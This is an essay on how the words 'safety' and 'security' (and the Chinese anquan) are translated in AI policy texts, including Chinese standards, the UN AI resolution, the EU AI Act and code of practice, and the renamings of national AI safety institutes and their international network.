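*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) says that the second version translates *anquan* as "safety" throughout. This seems slightly too strong, because the paper also quotes a line from that version about "security flaws", where the Chinese was very probably *anquan* too. The first version mixes the two words, and one of its headings is "Safety and security risks".

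An English reader who expects only accidents under "safety" would be surprised by the contents. In the first version, TC260 counts all of these as AI safety risks:

- models that present false information as fact;
- theft of a model's parameters, and attacks with misleading inputs;
- foreign export restrictions that cut off the supply of chips;
- fake news and "cognitive warfare";
- AI that tries to seize control from humans.

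The export restrictions come under "supply chain security", which is itself a subheading of "inherent safety risks".

The same committee was responsible for a 2025 national standard on generative AI, but there the Chinese authors chose "security". CSET's American translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), mostly uses "safety" instead because, according to a translators' note, the standard is mainly about preventing accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse or sabotage.

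Neither "safety" nor "security" fits the standard very well. Its list of 31 risks starts with content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system. The same translators, in their introduction to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), a translation of an earlier draft, said the draft focused primarily on output the Communist Party finds objectionable. A chatbot's criticism of the Party is not an accident and need not result from an attack. Chinese officials can call it an *anquan* risk because the word also covers the security of the state and its political system.

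English translators have changed how they translate *anquan*. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) is a partial English version of a paper on AI *anquan* from a government think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The translators called it the "AI Security White Paper" and used "security issues" in a passage that goes back to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Those laws are meant to stop robots from harming people, which most English speakers would now call AI safety. For a 2025 report from the same academy, Jeffrey Ding wrote "safety/security" in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. This is accurate but clumsy, and readers have to work out which meaning applies.

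### China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes

The China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA, held its first event at the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025, three days before Britain renamed its institute. It is a consortium of eight existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The summit's list of side events described it as the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute.

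Its English name is not a translation of its Chinese one, which puts development before *anquan* and calls the body a research "network". The English name puts "Safety" first, replaces "network" with "Association" and leaves out "research". DigiChina found an older website with the same Chinese name and a more literal English one, "China AI Development and Safety Network". *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), published by Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance the day after the Paris event, used another version. By July 2026 the institute was using the official English name.

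The change of order makes the association look more like the foreign institutes it was set up to work with, which may have been the purpose. It may also be a matter of style. The name of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which co-hosted a CnAISDA event that July, also changes order, with "strategy" before *anquan* in Chinese and "Security" before "Strategy" in English.

According to DigiChina, *anquan* in the association's name clearly means safety in the sense of the AI safety summits. But in early 2025 the association's English website offered to cooperate with "AI security research institutions around the world". Most of those institutions then had "Safety" in their names, so whoever wrote the text had probably translated *anquan* without checking what they were called.

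### Misreadings and glossaries

American researchers have warned about *anquan* for years. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) called it an "unfortunate linguistic ambiguity" that makes Chinese debates harder to follow. Nobody seems to have published a case in which official talks went wrong because of the word, but people have argued publicly about how to read one document.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge called *Rengong zhineng anquan chengnuo*, whose English version promised "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of Carnegie took it as a sign that Chinese and foreign developers agreed on safeguards against catastrophic risks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that this misreads the term. Ten of the seventeen had helped write the generative AI standard, in which political content comes first,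 so they probably had the Party's idea of *anquan* in mind.

China Media Project also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. DeepSeek's and Zhipu's named none and praised the government's efforts, while Alibaba's named some but also promoted official initiatives. The test is good evidence of political control over chatbots, but it can't show what the companies meant by the pledge. A company can obey the censors and also worry that its model will help someone make a weapon. *Anquan* covers both, so Singer and his critics may each be partly right.

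Glossaries are the most practical response so far. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have held unofficial talks on AI and security since October 2019. They had completed fourteen rounds by June 2026, when Tsinghua CISS published *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Each side wrote its own glossary to show the other what it meant by its terms, and they did not try to agree on one set of definitions.

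The American glossary, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), and the first Chinese one, Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), both begin with weapons. Later additions cover risk. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the two sides proposed twenty risk terms at a meeting in Munich on 13 and 14 February 2025, and each side defined nine of them.

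The American glossary has no entry for "safety" or "security", though it is precise about other terms. It defines a catastrophic risk, for example, partly by permanent harm to at least 20% of a nation's population. Under "reliable", it quotes a Defense Department principle about the "safety, security, and effectiveness" of AI, but doesn't explain how safety and security differ. Perhaps the words seemed too familiar to need defining. An explanation would have helped Chinese readers, who would normally see *anquan* for both.

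The entries on "loss of control" (*shikong*) in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) show how such an explanation can help. The Chinese experts write that the term has no established definition in Chinese writing on AI. They say it can mean that a thing no longer works according to set rules or people's wishes, or that people can no longer operate and manage it. The American definition covers only people's inability to direct or oversee an AI system. An ordinary malfunction could therefore count as *shikong* but not as "loss of control" in the American sense, a difference both sides need to know before either reports such an incident to the other.

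Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced on 26 September that China and the United States had agreed, during Xi's state visit, to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI-related incidents. Both governments wrote of "risks" and "incidents", which can be accidents or attacks, so they didn't have to choose between safety and security. But they gave the dialogue different names. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), four days before Trump signed the order that made the term official. The Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

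## The same official text in several languages: how translators handle both words

When an English text contains only "safety" or only "security", a translator into a one-word language can use the general word and leave readers to infer which is meant. When both words appear together, the translator has to find a second word, add a modifier or drop one of the ideas. UN translators had this problem in March 2024 with a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. Anyone translating the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the same problem with its "Safety and Security" chapter.

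### Three adjectives at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), without a vote on 21 March 2024. The United States led the drafting, and more than 120 other countries backed the resolution, according to Mishra's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). The UN has six official languages, and its translators worked from an English original.

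| Version | The three adjectives | Literal translation back into English | Solution for "secure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| French (draft) | *sûrs, sécurisés et dignes de confiance* | safe, secured and worthy of trust | a second word from the same family |
| Arabic | *ma'mūna, mu'ammana, mawthūqa* (المأمونة والمؤمَّنة والموثوقة) | safe, made safe and trusted | a second word from the same family |
| Russian | *bezopasnykh, zashchishchennykh i nadezhnykh* (безопасных, защищенных и надежных) | safe or secure, protected and reliable | a word meaning "protected" |
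| Spanish (draft) | *seguros, protegidos y fiables* | safe or secure, protected and reliable | a word meaning "protected" |
| Spanish (adopted) | *seguros y fiables* | safe or secure, and reliable | none: one adjective for both ideas |
| Chinese | *anquan, kekao he zhide xinlai* (安全、可靠和值得信赖) | safe or secure, reliable and worthy of trust | a word meaning "reliable" |

None of the translators used a modifier, probably because an adjective like "cybersecure" would sound odd in a title and would be too narrow.

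The UN General Assembly's French draft, *Saisir les possibilités offertes par des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle* (2024), uses a past participle for "secure", as do the Arabic, Russian and Spanish versions. Somebody has secured or protected a *sécurisé* or *zashchishchenny* system, while the words for "safe" only describe the system's condition. This fits the English distinction quite well, because engineers usually have to add defences against attackers on purpose. But the participle is a little weaker than "secure", since a protected system may still be easy to break into.

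These translators also used related words later in the resolution, where the Assembly encourages "mechanisms for securing data". "Securing" is *sécurisation* in the French text, *zashchita* in the Russian and *ta'mīn* in the Arabic. Each comes from the same verb as that version's adjective for "secure", so its readers can connect secure AI with protected data, as English readers can.

Chinese readers can't make this connection, because the UN's Chinese text uses *anquan* in the clause on data but *kekao*, which means that something works dependably, for the second adjective in the title. It also uses *kekao* for "reliable" in the resolution's definition of such systems and in a clause on authenticating content. A Chinese reader would naturally take *kekao* to be about failures, not attackers, so the translation of "secure" is closer to safety.

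The Chinese title keeps some of the idea of security, because *anquan* covers it. The translators may also have chosen *anquan kekao* for its sound, since it is a common pair in Chinese, as *anzen, anshin* is in Japanese. But someone who translated the Chinese title back into English without seeing the original would probably write "safe, reliable and trustworthy", which doesn't show that the Assembly meant two kinds of protection.

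The UN General Assembly's English draft defines the whole phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" rather than the separate adjectives. Under this definition, such systems are non-military, protect privacy, respect human rights and are "human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive", among other things. The definition mentions neither accidents nor attackers, so it does not help translators distinguish "safe" from "secure".

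The Spanish, Russian and Arabic translators used the same adjective for "trustworthy" in the title and "reliable" in the definition. This makes the definition partly circular in those languages, because it in effect defines reliable AI as AI that is reliable and has several other qualities. The French translation uses different terms, *dignes de confiance* for "trustworthy" and *fiables* for "reliable".

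### How Spanish lost an adjective

The UN General Assembly's Spanish draft of 11 March was titled *Aprovechar las oportunidades de sistemas seguros, protegidos y fiables de inteligencia artificial* (2024). The adopted version, *Aprovechar las oportunidades de sistemas seguros y fiables de inteligencia artificial* (2024), omits *protegidos* from the title and from everywhere else the three adjectives had appeared together.

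The Spanish editors probably dropped an adjective because they decided that *seguros* already covered both "safe" and "secure". They also changed *ciclo vital* ("life cycle") to *ciclo de vida*, which means the same, so they were evidently polishing the language. A lawyer who compared only the two Spanish texts might conclude that the countries had negotiated away a promise of protection, but that is very unlikely because the English title kept all three adjectives.

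The translators were right by the dictionary. A Spanish reader can still understand *seguros* to include defences against hackers, but cannot tell from the Spanish that the English text mentions them separately. A Spanish-speaking official would have to quote the English to argue that a system fell short of the resolution because it was safe but not secure.

The longer phrase still appears outside the UN. Vercelli, an Argentine scholar, cites the adopted resolution under the draft's title, which includes *protegidos*. A search for the exact wording of either Spanish title will therefore miss texts that use the other.

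### Nouns, accidents and malicious actors

The translators had less choice with nouns. In one clause the Assembly encourages investment in "physical security, artificial intelligence systems security, and risk management". The French draft has *sécurité* for both kinds of security, the Spanish versions have *seguridad*, and the Chinese has *anquan*. The Russian has *bezopasnost* three times in one line, because the translators also used it in their phrase for "safeguards".

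In English, this clause's "artificial intelligence systems security" suggests protecting AI systems from attack. *Seguridad de los sistemas de inteligencia artificial* and its Chinese equivalent could equally mean making sure that the systems don't cause accidents. A government that paid for research on unreliable medical chatbots could therefore claim to have followed the Spanish or Chinese text, but the claim would be hard to defend under the English one.

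The Arabic version separates the two nouns better than the others. It uses *amn* for both kinds of security in this clause and *salāma* for "online safety" in a later one, where the Chinese again uses *anquan*. But *salāma* also appears earlier, for the "integrity" of information. Its basic sense is soundness, so it can describe both an unharmed person and unaltered data. Integrity is one of the three properties in ISO/IEC 27000's definition of information security, so even the Arabic words don't match the English ones exactly.

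The passage that translates best uses neither "safety" nor "security". In it, the Assembly warns that badly or maliciously designed AI could "increase the potential risk for accidents and compound threats from malicious actors". The translators easily distinguished accidents from malicious people because every language has ordinary words for both.

The translators disagreed about "compound". The French and Arabic translators read it as a verb, meaning that AI makes the threats from malicious actors worse. The Spanish, Russian and Chinese translators read it as an adjective, meaning that AI increases the risk of complex or multiple threats. The English allows both readings, and the resulting difference in meaning is clearer than any that the translators' words for "secure" produced.

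Punctuation caused another difference. The English definition of safe, secure and trustworthy AI includes being human-centric, reliable and so on. The Chinese definition ends earlier, after the list of stages in a system's life cycle, and the sentence continues with *bixu*, "must". Read literally, the Chinese term for such AI refers to any non-military AI system, and the translation then requires those systems to be human-centred and reliable.

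This has little legal effect, because a General Assembly resolution of this kind makes recommendations and does not bind countries. It matters more if officials copy the wording from the version in their own language into national laws.

### A chapter title without official translations

The EU's AI Act puts special obligations on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, those with what the law calls "systemic risk". To help them comply, independent experts wrote a voluntary code, which the EU published on 10 July 2025. The code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and "Safety and Security", according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

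The last chapter has no official title in any EU language except English. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, notes on its *Code of Practice Explorer* website that the official code exists only in English. The site offers AI-generated translations, and the institute asks readers to report mistakes in them.

People writing about the code in other languages have had to decide for themselves how to render "Safety and Security". Enssib, a French graduate school for librarians, calls the chapter *le chapitre sur la sûreté et la sécurité* in its catalogue. The legal site datenrecht kept the English phrase in a German summary of an earlier draft.

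The table adds some titles that a translator could use. The ones marked "possible" are illustrations, not titles from published translations.

| Language | Title | Status | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | *sûreté et sécurité* | Enssib's catalogue | a second word |
| German | "Safety and Security" | datenrecht's summary | the English left as it is |
| German | *Sicherheit und Cybersicherheit* | possible | a modifier |
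| Spanish | *seguridad y protección* | possible | a word meaning "protection" |
| Italian | *sicurezza e protezione* | possible | a word meaning "protection" |
| Dutch | *veiligheid en beveiliging* | possible | a second word |

Dutch has a second ordinary noun, although the rough test of two fixed phrases classed it as a one-word language. *Veiligheid* is the general word, while *beveiliging*, from a verb meaning "to make safe", is used for guarding people, buildings and computers. *Beveiliging* is formed much like the participles in the UN resolution.

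### Why the code needs two words

A vague title matters because the chapter gives safety and security separate commitments. Under Commitment 5, on safety, companies take measures to keep the systemic risks from their models acceptable. Under Commitment 6, on security, they protect the models and the physical infrastructure against unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft.

The code therefore uses "security" roughly for protecting the model from outsiders and "safety" for protecting the world from the model, even when a criminal is using it. Under the code, training a model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons is a safety measure, and so is making those refusals harder to get around. The British government, in contrast, gave biological weapons as an example of a security risk when it renamed its institute.

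A translator who used one word for both "safety" and "security" would quickly run into problems. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the English text, has a step in which companies implement "safety and/or security mitigations". In German this could become *Sicherheits- und/oder Sicherheitsmaßnahmen*, which makes no sense because both alternatives are the same word. The numbers of the two commitments follow in the same sentence, so a careful reader could still work out the meaning.

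An exemption in the code could cause a more serious misunderstanding. Commitment 6 doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose parameters anybody can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. Commitment 5 has no such exemption. If a German summary reported that weaker models were exempt from the *Sicherheitsmaßnahmen*, a company might think it could skip the safety measures too.

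French has two words, *sûreté* and *sécurité*, but the law makes them awkward to use. In Article 1 of the French version of the AI Act, the European Union aims to protect *la santé*, *la sécurité* and fundamental rights, where the English has "health, safety, fundamental rights", so *sécurité* means safety there. In Enssib's description of the code, the word order suggests that *sûreté* means safety and *sécurité* means security. A French lawyer who read the Act and then a code translated this way would find *sécurité* used for safety in the first and for security in the second.

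*Cybersécurité* would avoid this problem, and the equivalent prefix would work in German and Spanish. The term would also have some legal support, since the code describes the purpose of Commitment 6 as "cybersecurity protection". But a reader might not expect "cybersecurity" to include the locks on a data centre, and the commitment also covers physical infrastructure.

### When a security system is not a safety component

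The European Union (2024) published the AI Act in its Official Journal on 12 July 2024. The translators mostly rendered "safety" with the general word and "security" with the same word plus a modifier.

Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, relies on the difference between safety and security. An AI system can count as "high-risk", and so fall under stricter rules, if it is a "safety component" in the running of critical infrastructure such as roads or the water supply. The recital gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example, but excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity.

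| Language | "Safety component" | "Cybersecurity" | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | *Sicherheitsbauteil* | *Cybersicherheit* | a modifier |
| French | *composant de sécurité* | *cybersécurité* | a modifier |
| Spanish | *componente de seguridad* | *ciberseguridad* | a modifier |
| Italian | *componente di sicurezza* | *cibersicurezza* | a modifier |
| Dutch | *veiligheidscomponent* | *cyberbeveiliging* | a second word with a modifier |

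German readers need the exclusion more than English readers do, because a *Sicherheitsbauteil* could easily be a firewall. Without the recital, a water company might reasonably think its intrusion detector was high-risk. The exclusion seems almost unnecessary in English, since few people would call a program that detects hackers a safety component.

German also adds a modifier to *Sicherheit* to refer to the defence of the state. In its German questions and answers on the Act, the European Commission explains that the rules do not apply to AI systems that serve only military purposes, defence or *nationale Sicherheit*. Both *Cybersicherheit* and *nationale Sicherheit* are clear enough that *Sicherheit* alone can mean safety.

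But some security is neither digital nor national. Suppose a waterworks uses AI cameras to spot people climbing over the fence. An English-speaking lawyer could argue that this is a security system and therefore not a safety component. A German lawyer would have a harder time arguing this, because *Sicherheitsbauteil* fits the cameras and the recital excludes only *Cybersicherheit*. The two versions could lead to different answers about whether the stricter rules apply.

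### Which version counts

The EU has 24 official languages. In *CILFIT* (1982), the EU's Court of Justice held that all language versions of a law are equally authentic and that interpreting a provision involves comparing them. The English version of the AI Act therefore has no special legal status, even if officials negotiated it mostly in English.

The Court had already shown how this works in *Stauder* (1969), a case about cheap butter for people on welfare. The German version and one other required buyers to show a coupon with their name on it. The others required only a coupon referring to the person concerned. A man in Ulm objected to giving his name to the shop. The Court refused to read one version in isolation and chose the less demanding meaning, because it was enough to achieve the scheme's aim.

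*Bouchereau* (1977) is more useful for safety and security because it concerned a repeated word. The British government argued that "measures" must have the same meaning in two articles of a directive. The Court found that every language version except the Italian used different terms in the two articles, and it refused to draw any legal conclusion from the terminology. It held that when versions differ, judges must look to the purpose and general scheme of the rules.

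By the same reasoning, a company could not argue that *Sicherheit* must always mean one thing in the AI Act because the German text repeats the word, and the owner of the waterworks could not win simply by pointing to the English word "safety". Judges would ask what the rules on safety components are for. Recital 55 describes such components as directly protecting the physical integrity of infrastructure, or people's health and safety. Cameras that keep out saboteurs arguably protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, so the broader German reading might prevail. But the recital is not binding by itself, and a court could decide that the legislators were thinking only of failures and accidents.

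The rule makes a missing word less dangerous in EU legislation than in most other texts. If the German version is vague, a judge can look at the Dutch or English one. But an engineer at a water company is unlikely to read the law in several languages before deciding whether it applies to a product, and most such decisions never reach a court.

Readers of a translated code of practice don't have this protection. The code is a voluntary tool, not legislation, and it states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Only the English version is official, so a judge has no other version to compare it with. Companies from non-English-speaking countries, such as Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral AI, have signed the code. If a translation misled them about safety and security, the English text would still apply.

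The Commission could change this by using Article 56 of the AI Act, which lets it approve a code of practice and make it generally valid across the EU through an implementing act, a binding measure that fills in the details of a law. The EU publishes acts of general application in its official languages. If the code became part of such an act, translators would have to choose words for "safety" and "security" in each language, and courts would treat those choices as equal to the English.

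## How far the renamings spread: the international network, newer institutes and the foreign press

Britain and the United States, two of the most prominent members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, had both taken "safety" out of their own institutes' names by June 2025. The network still had its original name when it met in Vancouver that July, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a photograph of the directors under that name. The network changed its name in December, which resolved the mismatch.

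### The network drops "safety"

The network has ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched it at the Seoul summit in May 2024. *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that Germany and Italy had signed the network's founding statement and were possible members, but that the American government announced in September 2024 that Kenya would take the last place.

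Safety was only part of the network's original aim. The American government promised a scientific basis for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI in a NIST fact sheet for the network's first meeting, held in San Francisco in November 2024. The UN General Assembly had used the same three adjectives that March.

At their fourth meeting, in San Diego in December 2025, the members agreed on the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's announcement of 9 December, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the change to "long-term priorities and pace of AI development". This doesn't explain why "safety" was dropped, since fast progress is just as good a reason to study safety. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave a slightly fuller reason, writing that the network had "re-focused"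 on the science behind evaluation to build trust and support confident adoption of AI. Journalists concentrated on the missing word. A day before the British announcement, Hersey and Yoo (2025) reported the change for the news service MLex in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*.

Nobody seems to have said publicly who proposed the new name. The British government wrote that the meeting "confirmed" it, and J-AISI wrote only that "it was agreed". Some indirect evidence suggests American influence. The American centre hosted the meeting, and its name already contained neither "safety" nor "security". The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, from July 2025, had also called for a "measurement science" for AI. But Britain had dropped "safety" first, and it became the network's coordinator when the name changed. The United States had chaired the network at the start, and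 slides from the Korea AI Safety Institute show that the chair was undecided from the Paris summit in February 2025 to July.

The new name refers to measuring and evaluating AI, which all the members could agree they do. "Security" would have suited Britain and France but not Canada, Japan, Korea or Singapore. The new name is also easy to translate, because "measurement", "evaluation" and "science" have ordinary equivalents in all the languages discussed here.

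Members differ in how they treat the network's old name. British officials usually add "formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes". J-AISI still used the old name as a section heading in its English report of March 2026, with the new one in the text below. In contrast, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits the Center for AI Standards and Innovation with founding the network in November 2024, seven months before the centre had that name. NIST does not use the word "safety" anywhere in this account, and describes the centre's aims in the network as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence.

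### Members' names in the joint papers

Members of the network published two papers in January 2026 on tests they had run together. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) covers how well models refuse harmful requests in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) covers AI agents.

Both papers list the participants as "AI Safety Institutes (AISIs) and government mandated offices" from eight members, followed by the UK AI Security Institute, which is evidently listed separately because of its new name. France is in the first group, although its institute's English name usually includes "Security" too, perhaps because the writers counted it as a government office. Vij and colleagues soon drop the distinction and call all the participants "AISIs", which works because the British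 acronym never changed.

The United States is on neither list. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of who controls shared tests, confirms that the country took no part in the exercise on agents.

These papers use the network's new name for both exercises, although the members had finished them and released reports on them by July 2025, before the name changed. As a result, the 2025 reports can be found by searching for the old name and the 2026 papers about the same work by searching for the new one.

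The members did not divide the work on agents according to their names. Singapore's institute, which has "Safety" in its name, led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the British institute led those on cybersecurity. The British government lists fraud as a security risk, and leaks count as a security problem under ISO/IEC 27000. Yet the exercise was officially about "agentic safety".

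In the language exercise, the institutes avoided classifying harms as safety or security problems. They translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two models in ten languages on five subjects: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Each subject had a written criterion. For non-violent crime, an answer was acceptable if it did not endorse or enable offences such as money laundering. The people judging the answers could apply this rule without deciding whether money laundering is a safety or a security problem.

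Even with such criteria, the institutes had to refine their definitions as they worked and add a "not applicable" category for awkward cases. Vij and colleagues concluded that literal translations of prompts were not good enough. Safeguards were generally a little weaker in other languages than in English, and protection against jailbreaking was the weakest of the five.

Two of the tested languages, Malay and Swahili, count as one-word languages by a version of the earlier rough test. Malay *keselamatan* and Swahili *usalama* each appear in both the name of the UN Security Council and the phrase for road safety.

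It is hard to tell whether the network's work changed along with its name. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, from November 2026, found no published joint exercise after the one in July 2025. The members have instead agreed on guidance for evaluators, including a first best-practice document completed around their meeting in Seoul in July 2026. This fits a name about measurement, but the members may have just needed more time to prepare another exercise.

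The members have not made their names more alike. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's account of the Seoul meeting, introduces articles by the Singapore AI Safety Institute, the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute and the French National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security.

### Singapore, India and Australia

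Singapore, India and Australia all gave their institutes English names with "Safety". Singapore was the first of the three, in May 2024, when its government designated the existing Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as the Singapore AI Safety Institute. India announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025, two weeks before Britain renamed its own. India is not a member of the network, although the network held its fifth meeting there in February 2026.

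Australia is a better test of British influence because it chose its name later. It was a founding member of the network but had no institute, and took part through its industry department. In November 2025, only days before the network dropped "Safety" from its own name, the government announced an Australian AI Safety Institute, to open in early 2026. Australian officials had by then known about the British change for nine months and could have copied it without having to translate it.

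In India the English name matters more than a name in a one-word language would, but Hindi speakers might not notice a change from "safety" to "security" like the British one. Hindi uses *suraksha* both in the usual phrase for a safety standard and in the name of the UN Security Council. Indian Railways distinguishes the two ideas, using *sanraksha* for preventing accidents and *suraksha* for its police force. A Hindi translator could use the same distinction for AI, though railway passengers may not know it.

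The trend away from "safety" has gone furthest in the United States. Besides the testing centre, NIST runs a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations that began as the AI Safety Institute Consortium. In 2026 NIST reorganised it as the NIST AI Consortium, to develop measurements that "promote the development and use of AI". FedScoop, a news site about government technology, described the official wording as continuing the trend away from safety. One of the consortium's six task groups still deals with the bias and limitations of generative tools, whereas Britain largely dropped its work on bias when it dropped "safety".

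No other national institute seems to have replaced "Safety" with "Security" alone. Germany came closest in August 2026 but used both words. The table lists the main bodies in order of founding or first announcement.

| Body | Name in its own language | Literal meaning | English name | Date | Change since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | *Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial* | Spanish agency for the supervision of AI | Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence | August 2023 (statute) | none |
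| Britain | English | – | AI Security Institute | November 2023 | "Safety" became "Security", February 2025 |
| United States | English | – | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | November 2023 | "AI Safety Institute" became "Center for AI Standards and Innovation", June 2025; present name since autumn 2026 |
| Japan | *AI Sēfuti Insutityūto* | AI Safety Institute, in loanwords | Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | none |
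| Singapore | English | – | Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | none |
| Canada | English, and *Institut canadien de la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* | Canadian institute for AI *sécurité* | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | November 2024 | none |
| International network | English | – | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | November 2024 (first meeting) | "AI Safety Institutes" dropped, December 2025 |
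| South Korea | *Ingongjineung Anjeon Yeonguso* | AI *anjeon* research institute | AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | none |
| India | English | – | IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025 | none known |
| France | *Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* | national institute for the evaluation and *sécurité* of AI | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security | January 2025 | none |
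| China | *Zhongguo rengong zhineng fazhan yu anquan yanjiu wangluo* | China AI development and *anquan* research network | China AI Safety and Development Association | February 2025 | none in Chinese; the English varied at first |
| Australia | English | – | Australian AI Safety Institute | November 2025 (announced) | none known |
| Germany | AISI Deutschland; *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut* in the press | AI *Sicherheit* institute | AI Safety and Security Institute | August 2026 | founded since then |

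Specialists and journalists still use the old name for this type of organisation. An encyclopedia article titled *Artificial intelligence safety institute* lists the British and American bodies as examples and records that both have new names.

### The British change in six languages

Foreign journalists reporting the British change had to decide whether to translate the two names. The next table shows the most natural translations, which are illustrations, not quotations from news reports.

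| Language | "AI Safety Institute" | "AI Security Institute" | Does the change show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut* | *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut* | no |
| Spanish | *Instituto de Seguridad de la IA* | *Instituto de Seguridad de la IA* | no |
| Chinese | *rengong zhineng anquan yanjiusuo* | *rengong zhineng anquan yanjiusuo* | no |
| French | *Institut de sécurité de l'IA* or *Institut de sûreté de l'IA* | *Institut de sécurité de l'IA* | only with *sûreté* |
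| Japanese | *AI Sēfuti Insutityūto* | *AI Sekyuriti Insutityūto* | yes |
| Korean | *AI Anjeon Yeonguso* | *AI Boan Yeonguso* | yes |

If a headline translated both the old and new names of Britain's institute into German, Spanish or Chinese, the two names would be identical. Writers can avoid this by keeping the English names, as Zhao does in Chinese. J-AISI also keeps the English, although loanwords could have shown the difference in Japanese.

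A French journalist could follow Institut Montaigne's translation of the old name and use *sûreté* for "safety" and *sécurité* for "security", but readers who work in aviation would understand the change backwards, because their field uses the two words the other way round.

Japanese and Korean readers would see that the name had changed, but they might overestimate the change, because *sekyuriti* and *boan* both suggest computer security. They could easily take it for a "pivot to cybersecurity", as TechRadar's headline writer did.

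The Korea AI Safety Institute avoided choosing between *anjeon* and *boan*. Its slides about the network list *Yeongguk AISI myeongching byeongyeong* ("change of the British AISI's name") next to the change of government in the United States. The acronym stayed the same, so a Korean reader who didn't already know about the renaming would not learn from this line what had changed.

Comments on the renaming can be harder to translate than the names. MacKenzie, in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*, quotes Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who argued that safety and security go together: "We can't be secure when AI is unsafe". A literal German version, *Wir können nicht sicher sein, wenn KI unsicher ist*, sounds like a truism because it uses *sicher* for "secure" and *unsicher* for "unsafe". It could also mean that we can't be certain when AI is uncertain.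 A translator would have to add modifiers or explain the English.

### The American centre in foreign headlines

The American change of June 2025 is much easier to translate because "standards" and "innovation" have clear equivalents. When the centre's director resigned in July 2026, the Taiwanese news site TechNews translated the centre's name as *rengong zhihui biaozhun yu chuangxin zhongxin* ("AI standards and innovation centre") and added the English in brackets. 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va* (2026) keeps the English name and describes the body in French as the centre responsible for AI standards. Neither description includes a word for safety or security, so both gave readers an accurate idea of the new name.

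Four months later Euronews, a European broadcaster that publishes in many languages, used the word "safety" to describe the US centre, which had dropped it from its name seventeen months earlier. The broadcaster's English report, *Washington's AI safety watchdog left leaderless* (2026), also has the shorter headline "US centre for AI safety left leaderless". An Associated Press story that ABC News published the day before used almost the same description.

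Other editions of Euronews translated the description in different ways:

- German: *US-AI-Sicherheitszentrum CAISSI* (2026), "US AI *Sicherheit* centre CAISSI";
- French: *Le centre américain de sécurité de l'IA CAISSI sans direction* (2026), "the American centre for AI *sécurité*, CAISSI, without leadership";
- Spanish: *¿Quién vigila la IA en EE.UU.?* (2026), "Who watches over AI in the US?", followed by *su centro de seguridad, sin jefe*, "its *seguridad* centre, without a boss";
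- Russian: *tsentr proverki II na bezopasnost*, "centre for checking AI for *bezopasnost*";
- Arabic: *markaz amrīkī li-ikhtibār al-dhakāʾ al-iṣṭināʿī*, "an American centre for testing AI".

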